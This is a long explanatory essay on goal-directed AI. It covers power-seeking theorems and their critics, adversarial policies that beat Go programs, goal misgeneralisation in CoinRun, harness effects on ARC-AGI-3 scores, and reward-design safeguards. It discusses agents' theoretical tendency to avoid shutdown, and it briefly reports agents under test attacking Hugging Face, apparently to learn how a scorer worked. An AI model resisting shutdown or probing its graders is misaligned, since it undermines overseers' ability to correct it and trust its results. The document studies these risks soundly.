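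Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At a dead end, the agent collects the same reward forever, and the POWER is 1/2. If it can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it can take the better of two rewards, and the POWER is 2/3. If it can choose among $n$ states to stay in, counting the current one, all within one step, the POWER is $n/(n+1)$. Each new option adds less to the POWER than the one before. With nine states the POWER is 0.9, and a tenth adds less than 0.01.

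Turner and colleagues then prove that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies keep options open for most reward functions. Suppose a left-hand door leads to one room and a right-hand door leads to two. The agent can't come back, it can settle in any room it reaches, and only its long-run average reward matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 5, 3 and 1 to the three rooms, and in four of them the right-hand door leads to the 5. For any reward function that favours the left, swapping the left-hand room's reward with that of a suitable room on the right gives a function that favours the right, so functions that favour the left can never be in the majority.

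This is also what "most" means in the theorem. For every reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states favour the side with more options as favour the other side. When the side with more options offers something extra that could be the best choice, the same can't also be true of the side with fewer options.

Some of the results apply at every discount rate but need exact symmetries, while others apply more widely but only to agents that maximise average reward. Such agents will tend to avoid being switched off, since models often represent it as a single state with no exit. In Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while other moves leave thousands of possible futures open.

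The theorem helps an observer who doesn't know an agent's objective to guess which way it will go. It doesn't show that each agent values options. An agent that knows its world and wants the left-hand room will go left and lose nothing by giving up the other two. Option value arises when the agent itself expects to learn something before choosing.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions: the number of states is finite, the agent can see which state it is in, rewards depend only on states, and the policy is exactly optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to nearly optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They also give an example in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. Like the other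 measures, POWER counts only the states in the model, so the theorem gives an agent no reason to prepare for a flood it can't represent.

### How strong the tendency is

Counting states is a doubtful way to predict behaviour, because the count depends on how one describes the world. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

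A defender of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland as much the same. But then we can't predict the agent's choice from the number of states alone, and we need to know what it cares about. If the defender instead accepts that agents would prefer Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. Thorstad also objects to treating all rearrangements of a reward function alike. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would count against helping an old lady across the road, but that is no reason to expect a decent agent to mug her. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they add that avoiding bad ones may still be hard.

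Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examines what follows if an agent's desires are random. In a single choice between two actions, the desires are equally likely to favour either one. A bias appears when some choices lead to further choices. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day, and taking one ends the game. If there are ten prizes, and their values to the agent are independent and identically distributed, the first prize is the best only one time in ten, so the agent will wait with 90% probability.

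The bias is large here because the agent loses nothing by waiting and keeps nine other prizes available. Gallow argues that the bias may be slight in other decisions, and that an option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. A person asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. An agent that wants to deliver a pint of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first.

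A bias towards further choices can favour the more dangerous option. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. Random desires make the agent more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without destroying every competitor, and they consider it an open question exactly how strong such arguments are.

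These criticisms weaken predictions about what an unknown agent will do, but they don't affect the planner's reason for paying to learn about the dam, which depends on a definite objective and a definite chance of learning something useful.

### What flexibility costs

A pure optimiser can leave an extra option unused, so having one can never make it worse off, provided that keeping and considering the option uses no resources, other agents don't react to it, and the optimiser can trust its own later choices. In practice, at least one of these conditions often fails.

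Upkeep is the simplest cost of keeping an option open. If a spare pump costs 2 a year to maintain and has a 1% chance each year of preventing a loss of 80, its expected benefit is 0.8 a year, so the owner should get rid of it. Similarly, the flexible gripper scores 8 less than the specialised one whenever the goods arrive in standard boxes.

Considering options takes effort too. Suppose an agent must inspect every option before choosing, each inspection costs 0.01, and the options have random values between 0 and 1. With $n$ options, the expected result is

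$$\frac{n}{n+1} - 0.01n$$

The net benefit of keeping options open, after accounting for inspection, is highest at nine options, where it equals 0.81. With 99 options, inspecting them cancels the whole benefit. The agent could ignore most of them, but it would have to decide which ones, the problem that made Dennett's third robot fail.

Waiting has a downside even when it is otherwise free. The planner who lost 45 in electricity by waiting for information would have done better to build. Gallow similarly argues that being a billionaire would help with many goals, but that trying to become one takes too much time and risk to be a good plan for most people.

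Commitment can also bring gains that a flexible agent can't get. Suppose a tenant can sign a year's lease for 80 a month or rent month by month for 100. Renting monthly costs less on average only if the probability that the tenant will leave after six months is above 40%. The landlord charges less for the lease because the tenant has given up the option to leave.

Dekel and colleagues therefore drop Kreps's assumption that a larger menu is never worse. They say someone might prefer a smaller one because commitment may have strategic advantages, the extra items may be tempting, or a long menu may be hard to analyse. Their theory can identify the future circumstances in which an agent would want flexibility and those in which it would want to be bound.

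Gallow describes a more extreme case, in which an agent that wants only paperclips gives some up to avoid information. A perfectly reliable predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one back, and none otherwise. The agent will learn the prediction before deciding whether to hand one back, unless it gives up 90 paperclips to remain ignorant.

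If the agent learns the prediction, it will keep the last paperclip, since handing it back can no longer affect anything. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent will end with nothing. Suppose the agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it gives up 90 to stay ignorant, it will hand back the paperclip, because doing so is evidence that it received the 100. It then ends with 100 − 1 − 90 = 9, so staying ignorant is the better plan. An agent that could bind itself in advance to hand back the paperclip would end with 99. Giving up the later choice would therefore be worth 90 more than staying ignorant.

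Unlike the tenant's lease, this case depends on a predictor that is never wrong and on a disputed theory of choice, though Gallow says one could make the same points with a rival theory.

### Do options have value beyond their use?

In Kreps's formula, an item adds nothing to a menu's value if it isn't the best choice in any state. A pure optimiser whose objective doesn't mention options should therefore place no value on an option it is certain never to use. But its behaviour may not reveal why it values an option, because the same formula fits both someone who simply likes longer menus and someone with definite expectations about their future tastes.

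People may well value having choices for its own sake. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), people in a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. The frustration could mean that people value control in itself, or it could be a useful warning, learned or inherited, that positions with few options tend to turn out badly. The better performance fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

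An agent with an incomplete model might benefit from such a feeling. Suppose the buyer whose model omits state B adds a bonus of 10 to the score of any versatile tool. The flexible gripper now scores 102 against 100, so the buyer chooses it and thereby prepares for B, even though it cannot represent B. In this decision, the bonus gives the flexible gripper the same lead as assigning B a probability of about 11% would.

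However, the bonus is useful only if events like B happen often enough. If they never happen, the agent loses 8 every time it buys the flexible tool. Somebody, or a process such as evolution, has to set the size of the bonus, and a record of past surprises is the obvious guide. The bonus also has to reward options that are unlikely to all fail at once. If a robot has ten routes across the same floor, a single burst pipe could block them all.

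Options can therefore be worth more than the uses an agent can name, but for a pure optimiser the extra value still comes from the chance of using them. Designers could also make choice itself part of the objective, for instance because people would rather choose a meal than be given the same one. The system would then value options for their own sake and accept worse results elsewhere to keep them.

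## How trained systems behave in situations they were not trained for

Spare options help only if a system can find a good one quickly when something goes wrong. Researchers have tested this on a damaged walking robot, Go programs facing strange opponents, agents in a simple platform game, and language models playing games without instructions. All these systems gained their abilities by optimising fixed objectives, but some coped with unfamiliar situations and others failed badly.

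### A robot with a broken leg

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot the objective of walking as fast as possible, then damaged it by shortening a leg, cutting the power to a leg, or removing one or two legs. Engineers usually have robots diagnose such damage and follow a ready-made plan, which fails if nobody foresaw the fault. This robot could only measure its own speed with a depth camera, and had no diagnosis or plan to follow.

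It did have a store of about 13,000 gaits, which came from a simulation of the robot with all its legs intact. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that produced them, sorts gaits by the share of the time that each leg touches the ground. With five possible values for each of the six legs, there are $5^6$ = 15,625 combinations, or cells, and the algorithm looks for the fastest gait in each one:

1. It simulates some random gaits and notes the speed and the cell of each.
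2. It stores a gait if the cell is empty or if the gait is faster than the one already there.
3. It picks a stored gait at random, with equal chances for all, and makes a randomly altered copy.
4. It simulates the copy, which may belong in a different cell from the original, and stores it under the same rule.
5. It goes back to step 3.

The search took 40 million rounds and about two weeks on one computer. MAP-Elites uses speed to choose between gaits of the same type, unlike novelty search, which ignores the goal. MAP-Elites will keep a slow gait that hardly uses the middle left leg if no faster gait uses the legs in the same way.

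After the damage, the robot tried the gait with the best predicted speed, measured the result and corrected its predictions for similar gaits. If it has tested one gait $\chi$ and measured a speed $m$, its new prediction for any gait $x$ is, ignoring measurement noise,

$$\mu(x) = P(x) + k(x,\chi)\,\big(m - P(\chi)\big)$$

where $P$ is the speed in the stored map and $k$ is the similarity of the two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait and the robot manages only 0.05. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a stored speed of 0.28 drops to 0.08, while a gait with a similarity of 0.1 and a stored speed of 0.25 drops only to 0.225. The robot therefore abandons the whole family of gaits that depend on the broken leg after a test or two. It also favours gaits whose speed is still uncertain, and it stops when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed it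 predicts for any gait.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by the robot, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

When its legs were damaged or missing, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to recover. A robotic arm with broken joints recovered in a similar way in 14 conditions.

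The robot had no variable for a missing leg, so the damage was unforeseen by the agent. It could cope because the damage affected something it measured, and because the map already contained gaits that barely used the lost leg. Cully and colleagues also ran a standard learning method with the same objective but without the map. It searched directly through the 36 numbers that define a gait and found no working gait, so the variety of gaits stored in the map made the difference.

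How the gaits were described mattered less than the maze experiments with novelty search would suggest; six descriptions picked at random from a list of 63 gave similar results. But the method needs a robot that can tolerate several failed attempts and has some redundancy in its body. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a successor that also starts from a MAP-Elites map, and notes that good gaits for an intact robot tend to survive damage mainly in complex robots, such as humanoids and those with many legs. More recent work on legged robots often trains a single neural network in simulation on randomly varied floors, loads and faults.

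### Superhuman Go programs and a strange opponent

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This adversary could use a frozen copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not a strong player by ordinary standards.

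The adversary's best strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. The strategy also worked on other leading programs that the adversary had never played against, and human experts could learn it and win without a computer's help.

KataGo had a perfect model of the rules, its search could in principle reach every position in these games, and its objective was the right one. But its learned evaluation of these positions was unreliable, because its games against itself had seldom produced rings of this kind. Planning with a world model doesn't help much when the planner scores positions wrongly.

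KataGo's fixed objective can't explain its defeat, because the adversary was also optimised to win at Go and couldn't change that objective either. The difference was that the adversary had been trained to exploit KataGo's mistakes.

Later attempts to repair the weakness were only partly successful. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues examined three defences and trained a new adversary against each:

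- KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The new adversary won 91% of its games.
- The researchers trained KataGo against one adversary after another, so that each round dealt with the latest attack. The new adversary won 81%.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in a different way. The new adversary won 78%.

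The defences often stopped the attacks that the researchers already knew about, but most of the successful new attacks were also versions of the ring. The programs had learned to recognise particular examples but not the general lesson, which a human beginner can grasp from one explanation. These results concern the versions of KataGo available in 2024.

Trained systems other than Go programs also have weaknesses of this kind. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used a relative of MAP-Elites to look for weaknesses in TiZero, a trained system that plays simulated football. The method groups starting situations by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball is in. For each area, it keeps the situation with the highest *regret*, the amount by which TiZero falls short of what another policy would have achieved. One weakness it found involved the offside rule.

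These searches make trained systems look more fragile than they would be in ordinary accidents. The Go adversary played a great many games to find what KataGo handled worst, whereas nobody chooses a burst pipe to exploit a system's weaknesses. The searches are much more relevant to the argument about competing armies, where an opponent has good reason to look for such weaknesses. A system with superhuman average performance could still lose nearly every time to such an opponent.

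In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI systems to combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make, sometimes within a single domain. They argue that such errors don't by themselves show a lack of general intelligence, since humans also have blind spots and can reach their goals in only a small range of environments. This seems right, but an engineer deciding where to use a system still needs to know where its blind spots are.

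### Agents that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game that generates new levels automatically. The player starts at the left, jumps over pits and enemies, and finishes a level by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere.

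The agents still handled the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. As in the mazes where every door was red, pursuing either goal, getting the coin or reaching the right-hand end, earned the same reward in training.

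Another of their experiments bears on Land's claim that means turn into ends. The agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so picking up a key was always useful. In test levels with many keys and few chests, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use. They had come to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake, or at least beyond the point where it was useful. Training produced this behaviour without any competition between agents.

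The agents may have been seeking the right-hand wall or just following a habit of running right. Either way, they did not fail for lack of ingenuity. Being free to question a final goal would not have helped them much either, because nothing in the training levels suggested that the coin mattered more than the wall.

The agents missed the coin much less often when the researchers varied the training by placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the levels. An agent that always ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its training reward, so even a small difference in reward between the two goals affected what the agents learned.

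Designers may not know which variation to add, however, and the informative levels may be much rarer than 2%. Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level out of 1,000. Ignoring it lowers an agent's average score by only 0.1%, which training may never correct. But the agent's regret in that level is as high as it can be, so a method that concentrates on high-regret levels will keep returning to it. The researchers proved that an agent that came close enough to minimising its worst regret would not make this kind of mistake. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more reliable than ordinary training on random levels, though they did not always succeed. Such methods can't learn from variation that never occurs, so they still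 need a generator that sometimes puts the coin in an unusual place.

### Games without instructions

The CoinRun agents had no way to find out that the goal differed from the one they had learned. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, tests whether a player can discover the goal while playing. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions, including a click and an undo (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). AI models are told that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. The player has to work out what the actions do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning.

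The designers tried to rule out the usual shortcuts. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of real things, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Random play must not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts. Two games count as too similar if a program that solves both is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The designers also kept 110 games private and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones.

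If a good human player needs $h$ actions for a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. Later levels count for more, and the test stops an AI at about five times the human number of actions. A completed level therefore earns roughly 4% or more.

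In March 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Even slow solutions earn several per cent, so a score this low means the model left most levels unfinished. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at launch, under an earlier version of the scoring.

The claim that humans solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each one finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

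Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose quickly. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for that model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Why one model has two scores

The two results come from different *harnesses*, the software that passes each picture to the model and sends back its move. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features for managing long conversations. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, and when the conversation grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction.

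| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already described the problem in July, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is room for about 42 copies of the grid, and later levels can take more than 42 moves. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

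The gap is therefore mostly due to memory. Astra scored 34 points more with its own context management and reasoning effort set to none than it did with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Without extra reasoning, there should be little private reasoning to keep, which suggests that a usable record of earlier moves accounts for much of the gap. This is uncertain because the published scores don't separate the two settings.

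Which score is fairer depends on what it is meant to measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He concedes that different settings for different companies make comparisons harder. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got its score in the Standard harness. The like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The 99.9% figure is still a reasonable measure of how a complete system copes with unfamiliar games, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

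Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses with knowledge of three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a version of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Strategies worked out in advance helped only where the new game resembled the ones people had in mind, much as a repair plan helps a robot only with the faults its engineers foresaw.

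### How Astra learned the games

Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand it made up for each game. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms, which coordinates controlled them, and an ordered plan for extending and shortening them. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze. It then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

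With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to still need much more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

This is the best evidence so far that a trained system can build a new world model while it is acting. The games' designers had not told Astra what the mechanisms were, and it formed variables for them from what it saw. Those variables combined ideas it already had, such as length, rotation and position, so a critic like Roli could still deny that it had found anything truly new. But a warehouse robot that could do the same could probably represent water on the floor.

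The games were also easier to handle than a flood. Astra had a fixed goal, to win, and only had to find out what winning meant. It could see which level it had reached, so it knew when it had succeeded. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, nothing changes until the player acts, and a mistake rarely does more than add some moves. ARC Prize points out that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the system impressive but says that nobody knows how robustly it can build such models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that excellent results on one type of task don't justify assumptions about others.

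It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. A company can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the successful solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning without having been told it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) warns that progress on those versions may come mostly from training on large numbers of artificial examples, and that companies disclose too little about their data for anyone to check. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 make direct copying unlikely, but practice on thousands of company-made games in the same format would still help. If Astra had such practice, its score is weaker evidence of what it would do in a situation that nobody had thought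 of practising for.

### What the tests imply about fixed objectives

The walking robot is a clear counterexample to the argument that a pure optimiser fails when something happens that nobody planned for. It was close to a pure optimiser, with an explicit objective, a model that predicted the speed of each gait, and a rule that computed every choice from the model's predictions and their uncertainty. It recovered from damage that its model did not represent, without changing its objective.

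Astra did something more impressive but is weaker evidence about pure optimisers. Developers train language models to predict text and then to score well on many kinds of task, and this training can evidently produce a system that copes with unfamiliar games. But a trained system need not pursue the measures used to train it. A supporter of the argument could therefore say that Astra succeeds because it is not a pure optimiser, and its scores do not rule this out.

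The failures are not evidence against fixed objectives either. KataGo lost to a program with the same objective, and the CoinRun agents failed because their training never distinguished the goal their designers wanted from another that looked the same.

### Breadth of training, and the missing experiment

Variety in training seems to matter more, but only if the training varies in a relevant way. KataGo had played an enormous number of games, nearly all against opponents that played like itself. The CoinRun levels differed in every respect except the position of the coin. More of the same data would have left both weaknesses in place, but a small amount of data with the coin in other positions changed the CoinRun agents' behaviour. The robot's gaits varied in how they used each leg, and the damage affected its legs. Whoever chose to vary the gaits in this way needed a rough idea of what might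 change, but didn't need to foresee any particular injury.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't establish that very broad training solves this problem. Language models are often taken as proof that it does, and the explanation is plausible, because training on much of what people have written covers a little of everything. But Claude Opus 4.6 had also learned from an enormous range of text, and it scored 0.5%. Between March and September, the models changed in size, in their training on tasks that require many steps, in how they handled memory, and perhaps in how much they had been trained on similar games. Any one or more of these changes could account for the rise.

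A proper test of breadth would train systems of the same design, with the same computing power and the same amount of data, and vary only how diverse the data were. A test of the disputed argument would need a second difference as well:

| | Narrow training | Broad training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed final objective | System A | System B |
| Final objective open to revision | System C | System D |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of breadth, and comparing B with D would show whether the freedom to revise a final goal adds anything when breadth is equal. The CoinRun experiment with the randomly placed coin resembles the first comparison on a very small scale. None of the four tests compares B with D, although the critics' case against fixed objectives depends on that comparison.

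The second comparison would be hard to score. If the experimenters judged both systems by the original objective, system D would lose points whenever it changed its goal, even if the change was wise. If they judged D by its new goal, it could score well by choosing an easy one. Instead, they could ask people who had no part in designing either system to rate the results after each surprise, but the ratings would then depend on what those people cared about.

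## What follows for the design of goal-directed AI

When something happens that nobody planned for, a pure optimiser may cope by means its designer would have forbidden if they had thought of them. The designer may have more reason to fear this than the failure that the disputed argument predicts. The evolved repair that passed its test by returning an empty list was a harmless example of such a solution. A more resourceful system can find more of them, and its designers are less likely to have considered them all.

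### Unforeseen maxima

Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, sets out how a sensible-looking objective can lead to such a result:

1. A designer considers several things a system might do, and sees that the one with the highest score on the proposed objective is also one they would like.
2. The designer concludes that a system with this objective will do that thing.
3. The system searches a larger set of options and finds one with a higher score, which the designer never considered and would dislike.

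Yudkowsky's example is a proposal that Jürgen Schmidhuber made at a conference in 2009. Schmidhuber suggested that an AI should maximise its gain in compression, meaning the improvement over time in how briefly it can describe its sensor data. He expected this to motivate science and art, because both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would gain more compression by building a device that encrypts a very regular signal and later reveals the key.

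Suppose the device shows a million bits that look random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store them. The device then reveals a 256-bit key that decrypts the signal into a long row of ones. The AI can now store just the key and a short program. It has gained almost a million bits of compression without learning anything about the world, and it can do the same again with a new key.

This idea is creative by Yudkowsky's own definition. He suggests people overlook such options because they look for plans that are normal and good. A rule against encryption devices may not help much, since the next-best option is often very similar to the forbidden one. Tests can also miss the problem if the system has fewer options during development than it will have later.

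In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that designers can't avoid some gap between what they want and what a system does. Nobody can translate human wishes exactly into a formula. A trained model also fails to optimise the formula exactly, because its size and data are limited and its training method is imperfect. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once somebody optimises it hard, so the gap may matter more as systems improve.

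Suppose a warehouse rewards its robot for speed. Driving $x$ units faster than walking pace is worth $x - x^2/20$ to the firm, where the subtracted term reflects the accidents that faster robots cause. The benefit rises until $x = 10$, falls to zero at 20, and is −15 at 30, while the robot's score keeps rising. Designers who had tested only values of $x$ up to 8 would have seen both the score and the benefit rise.

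Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how far developers optimise it, because nobody can locate the turning point in advance. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't tell developers where to set the limit, since they can't know whether a particular limit lies below the turning point. Maier and colleagues also predict that people would lose control of such systems. This prediction assumes that capable agents tend to resist correction, and Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments for such tendencies are strong enough.

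One way to optimise less is to choose at random among good plans instead of taking the best, as Jessica Taylor's *quantiliser* does. If it picks from the top tenth of 1,000 plans and one of those 100 is disastrous, the risk is 1%, whereas a maximiser would choose the disastrous plan whenever it scored highest. But over 100 independent choices, the risk of at least one disaster is about 63%. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) note in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that a quantiliser will still pick harmful actions some of the time. A designer who wants more protection has to change what the system is trying to achieve.

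### Uncertainty about the objective

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, applies this idea to the objective a designer writes down. A robot using this method treats the written objective as evidence of what its designer wanted, but evidence that is reliable only for the surroundings the designer had in mind.

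"Inverse Reward Design" uses the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has never thought about lava, so her objective doesn't penalise it. In the real world, the shortest route crosses lava, and a robot that takes the objective literally may drive into it.

The method assumes that a designer is likely to write an objective that produces good behaviour in the training environment. The robot then works backwards from the objective to what the designer might really value:

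$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the set of weights the designer gave to features such as grass and dirt, and $w$ is a set she might really have wanted. $\tilde\phi$ is how much of each feature the robot would encounter in training if it followed the written objective. $P(w)$ is the robot's prior, and $\beta$ reflects how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing objectives. The factor $\tilde Z(w)$ corrects for weights that would make any written objective look good.

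There is no lava in training, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every objective the designer could have written. The lava weight therefore drops out of the calculation. The robot treats its instructions as containing no information about lava and keeps its prior beliefs about lava.

Knowing this isn't enough to make the robot careful. Suppose a shortcut across the lava gains 2 compared with the ordinary path, and the lava itself may be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal odds. Crossing is then worth −8, 2 or 12, with an average of

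$$\frac{-8 + 2 + 12}{3} = 2$$

A planner that maximises expected utility crosses the lava. The three possible lava values average zero, so the planner acts as it would if lava's value were known to be zero. A planner that ranks routes by their worst case takes the ordinary path, because the worst case is −8 for the lava route and 0 for the ordinary path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add this kind of cautious planning.

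Uncertainty does change what an expected-utility planner does if it can ask questions. An answer would let it cross in the two good cases and stay on the path in the bad one, for an expected value of (0 + 2 + 12)/3, or about 4.7. It should therefore be willing to ask if doing so lowers its expected utility by no more than about 2.7. The same reasoning justified buying a study of the dam. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect questions to the designer to be essential.

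"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious planner on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no category for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It mostly avoided lava when the designer's objective used those numbers directly. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. A system that sorts new things into existing categories too early loses the evidence that they are new.

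A robot can be cautious only about differences it can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its levels of red, green and blue. Their method considers only weighted sums of features, and no weighted sum of three colours is likely to capture what people think of every terrain. If none does, the true objective is missing from the robot's hypotheses, and more careful inference would not find it.

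A cautious robot also needs a baseline to compare its plans with. If the baseline is staying where it is, the robot will tend to stay put whenever it is very unsure. If the baseline is a typical training route, the robot will look for something familiar. The training route worked best on the grid maps, where a familiar route usually existed. Neither baseline is safe in general; for example, a robot that stops in a doorway during a fire may block the only exit.

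A robot that avoids the unknown also misses good surprises, such as a pot of gold that the designer forgot to mention. How much it misses depends on its rule for caution. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the cautious policy as one that keeps the variance of the possible rewards low. Suppose a new route might be worth 2, 12 or 22, and the old one is worth 0. A robot that judges routes by their worst case would take the new one, because even 2 is an improvement. But the new route has the same variance as the lava route, so a robot that penalised variance heavily enough would reject a route that couldn't turn out badly.

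### Penalties for lost options

A robot can do less accidental damage if it avoids closing off possibilities. Designers call unwanted changes that aren't part of the task *side effects*. They can't list them all, a difficulty that resembles the original frame problem.

Rewarding a robot for being able to undo its actions is a simple remedy, but many tasks require actions that can't be undone. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Once the robot has broken an egg, it has lost its reward for reversibility, so it would lose no more of that reward by setting the kitchen on fire.

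*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue other objectives. It replaces the ordinary reward $R$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ with

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

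$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total future reward the robot could collect on an auxiliary objective $i$ if it took action $a$ and then pursued that objective as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

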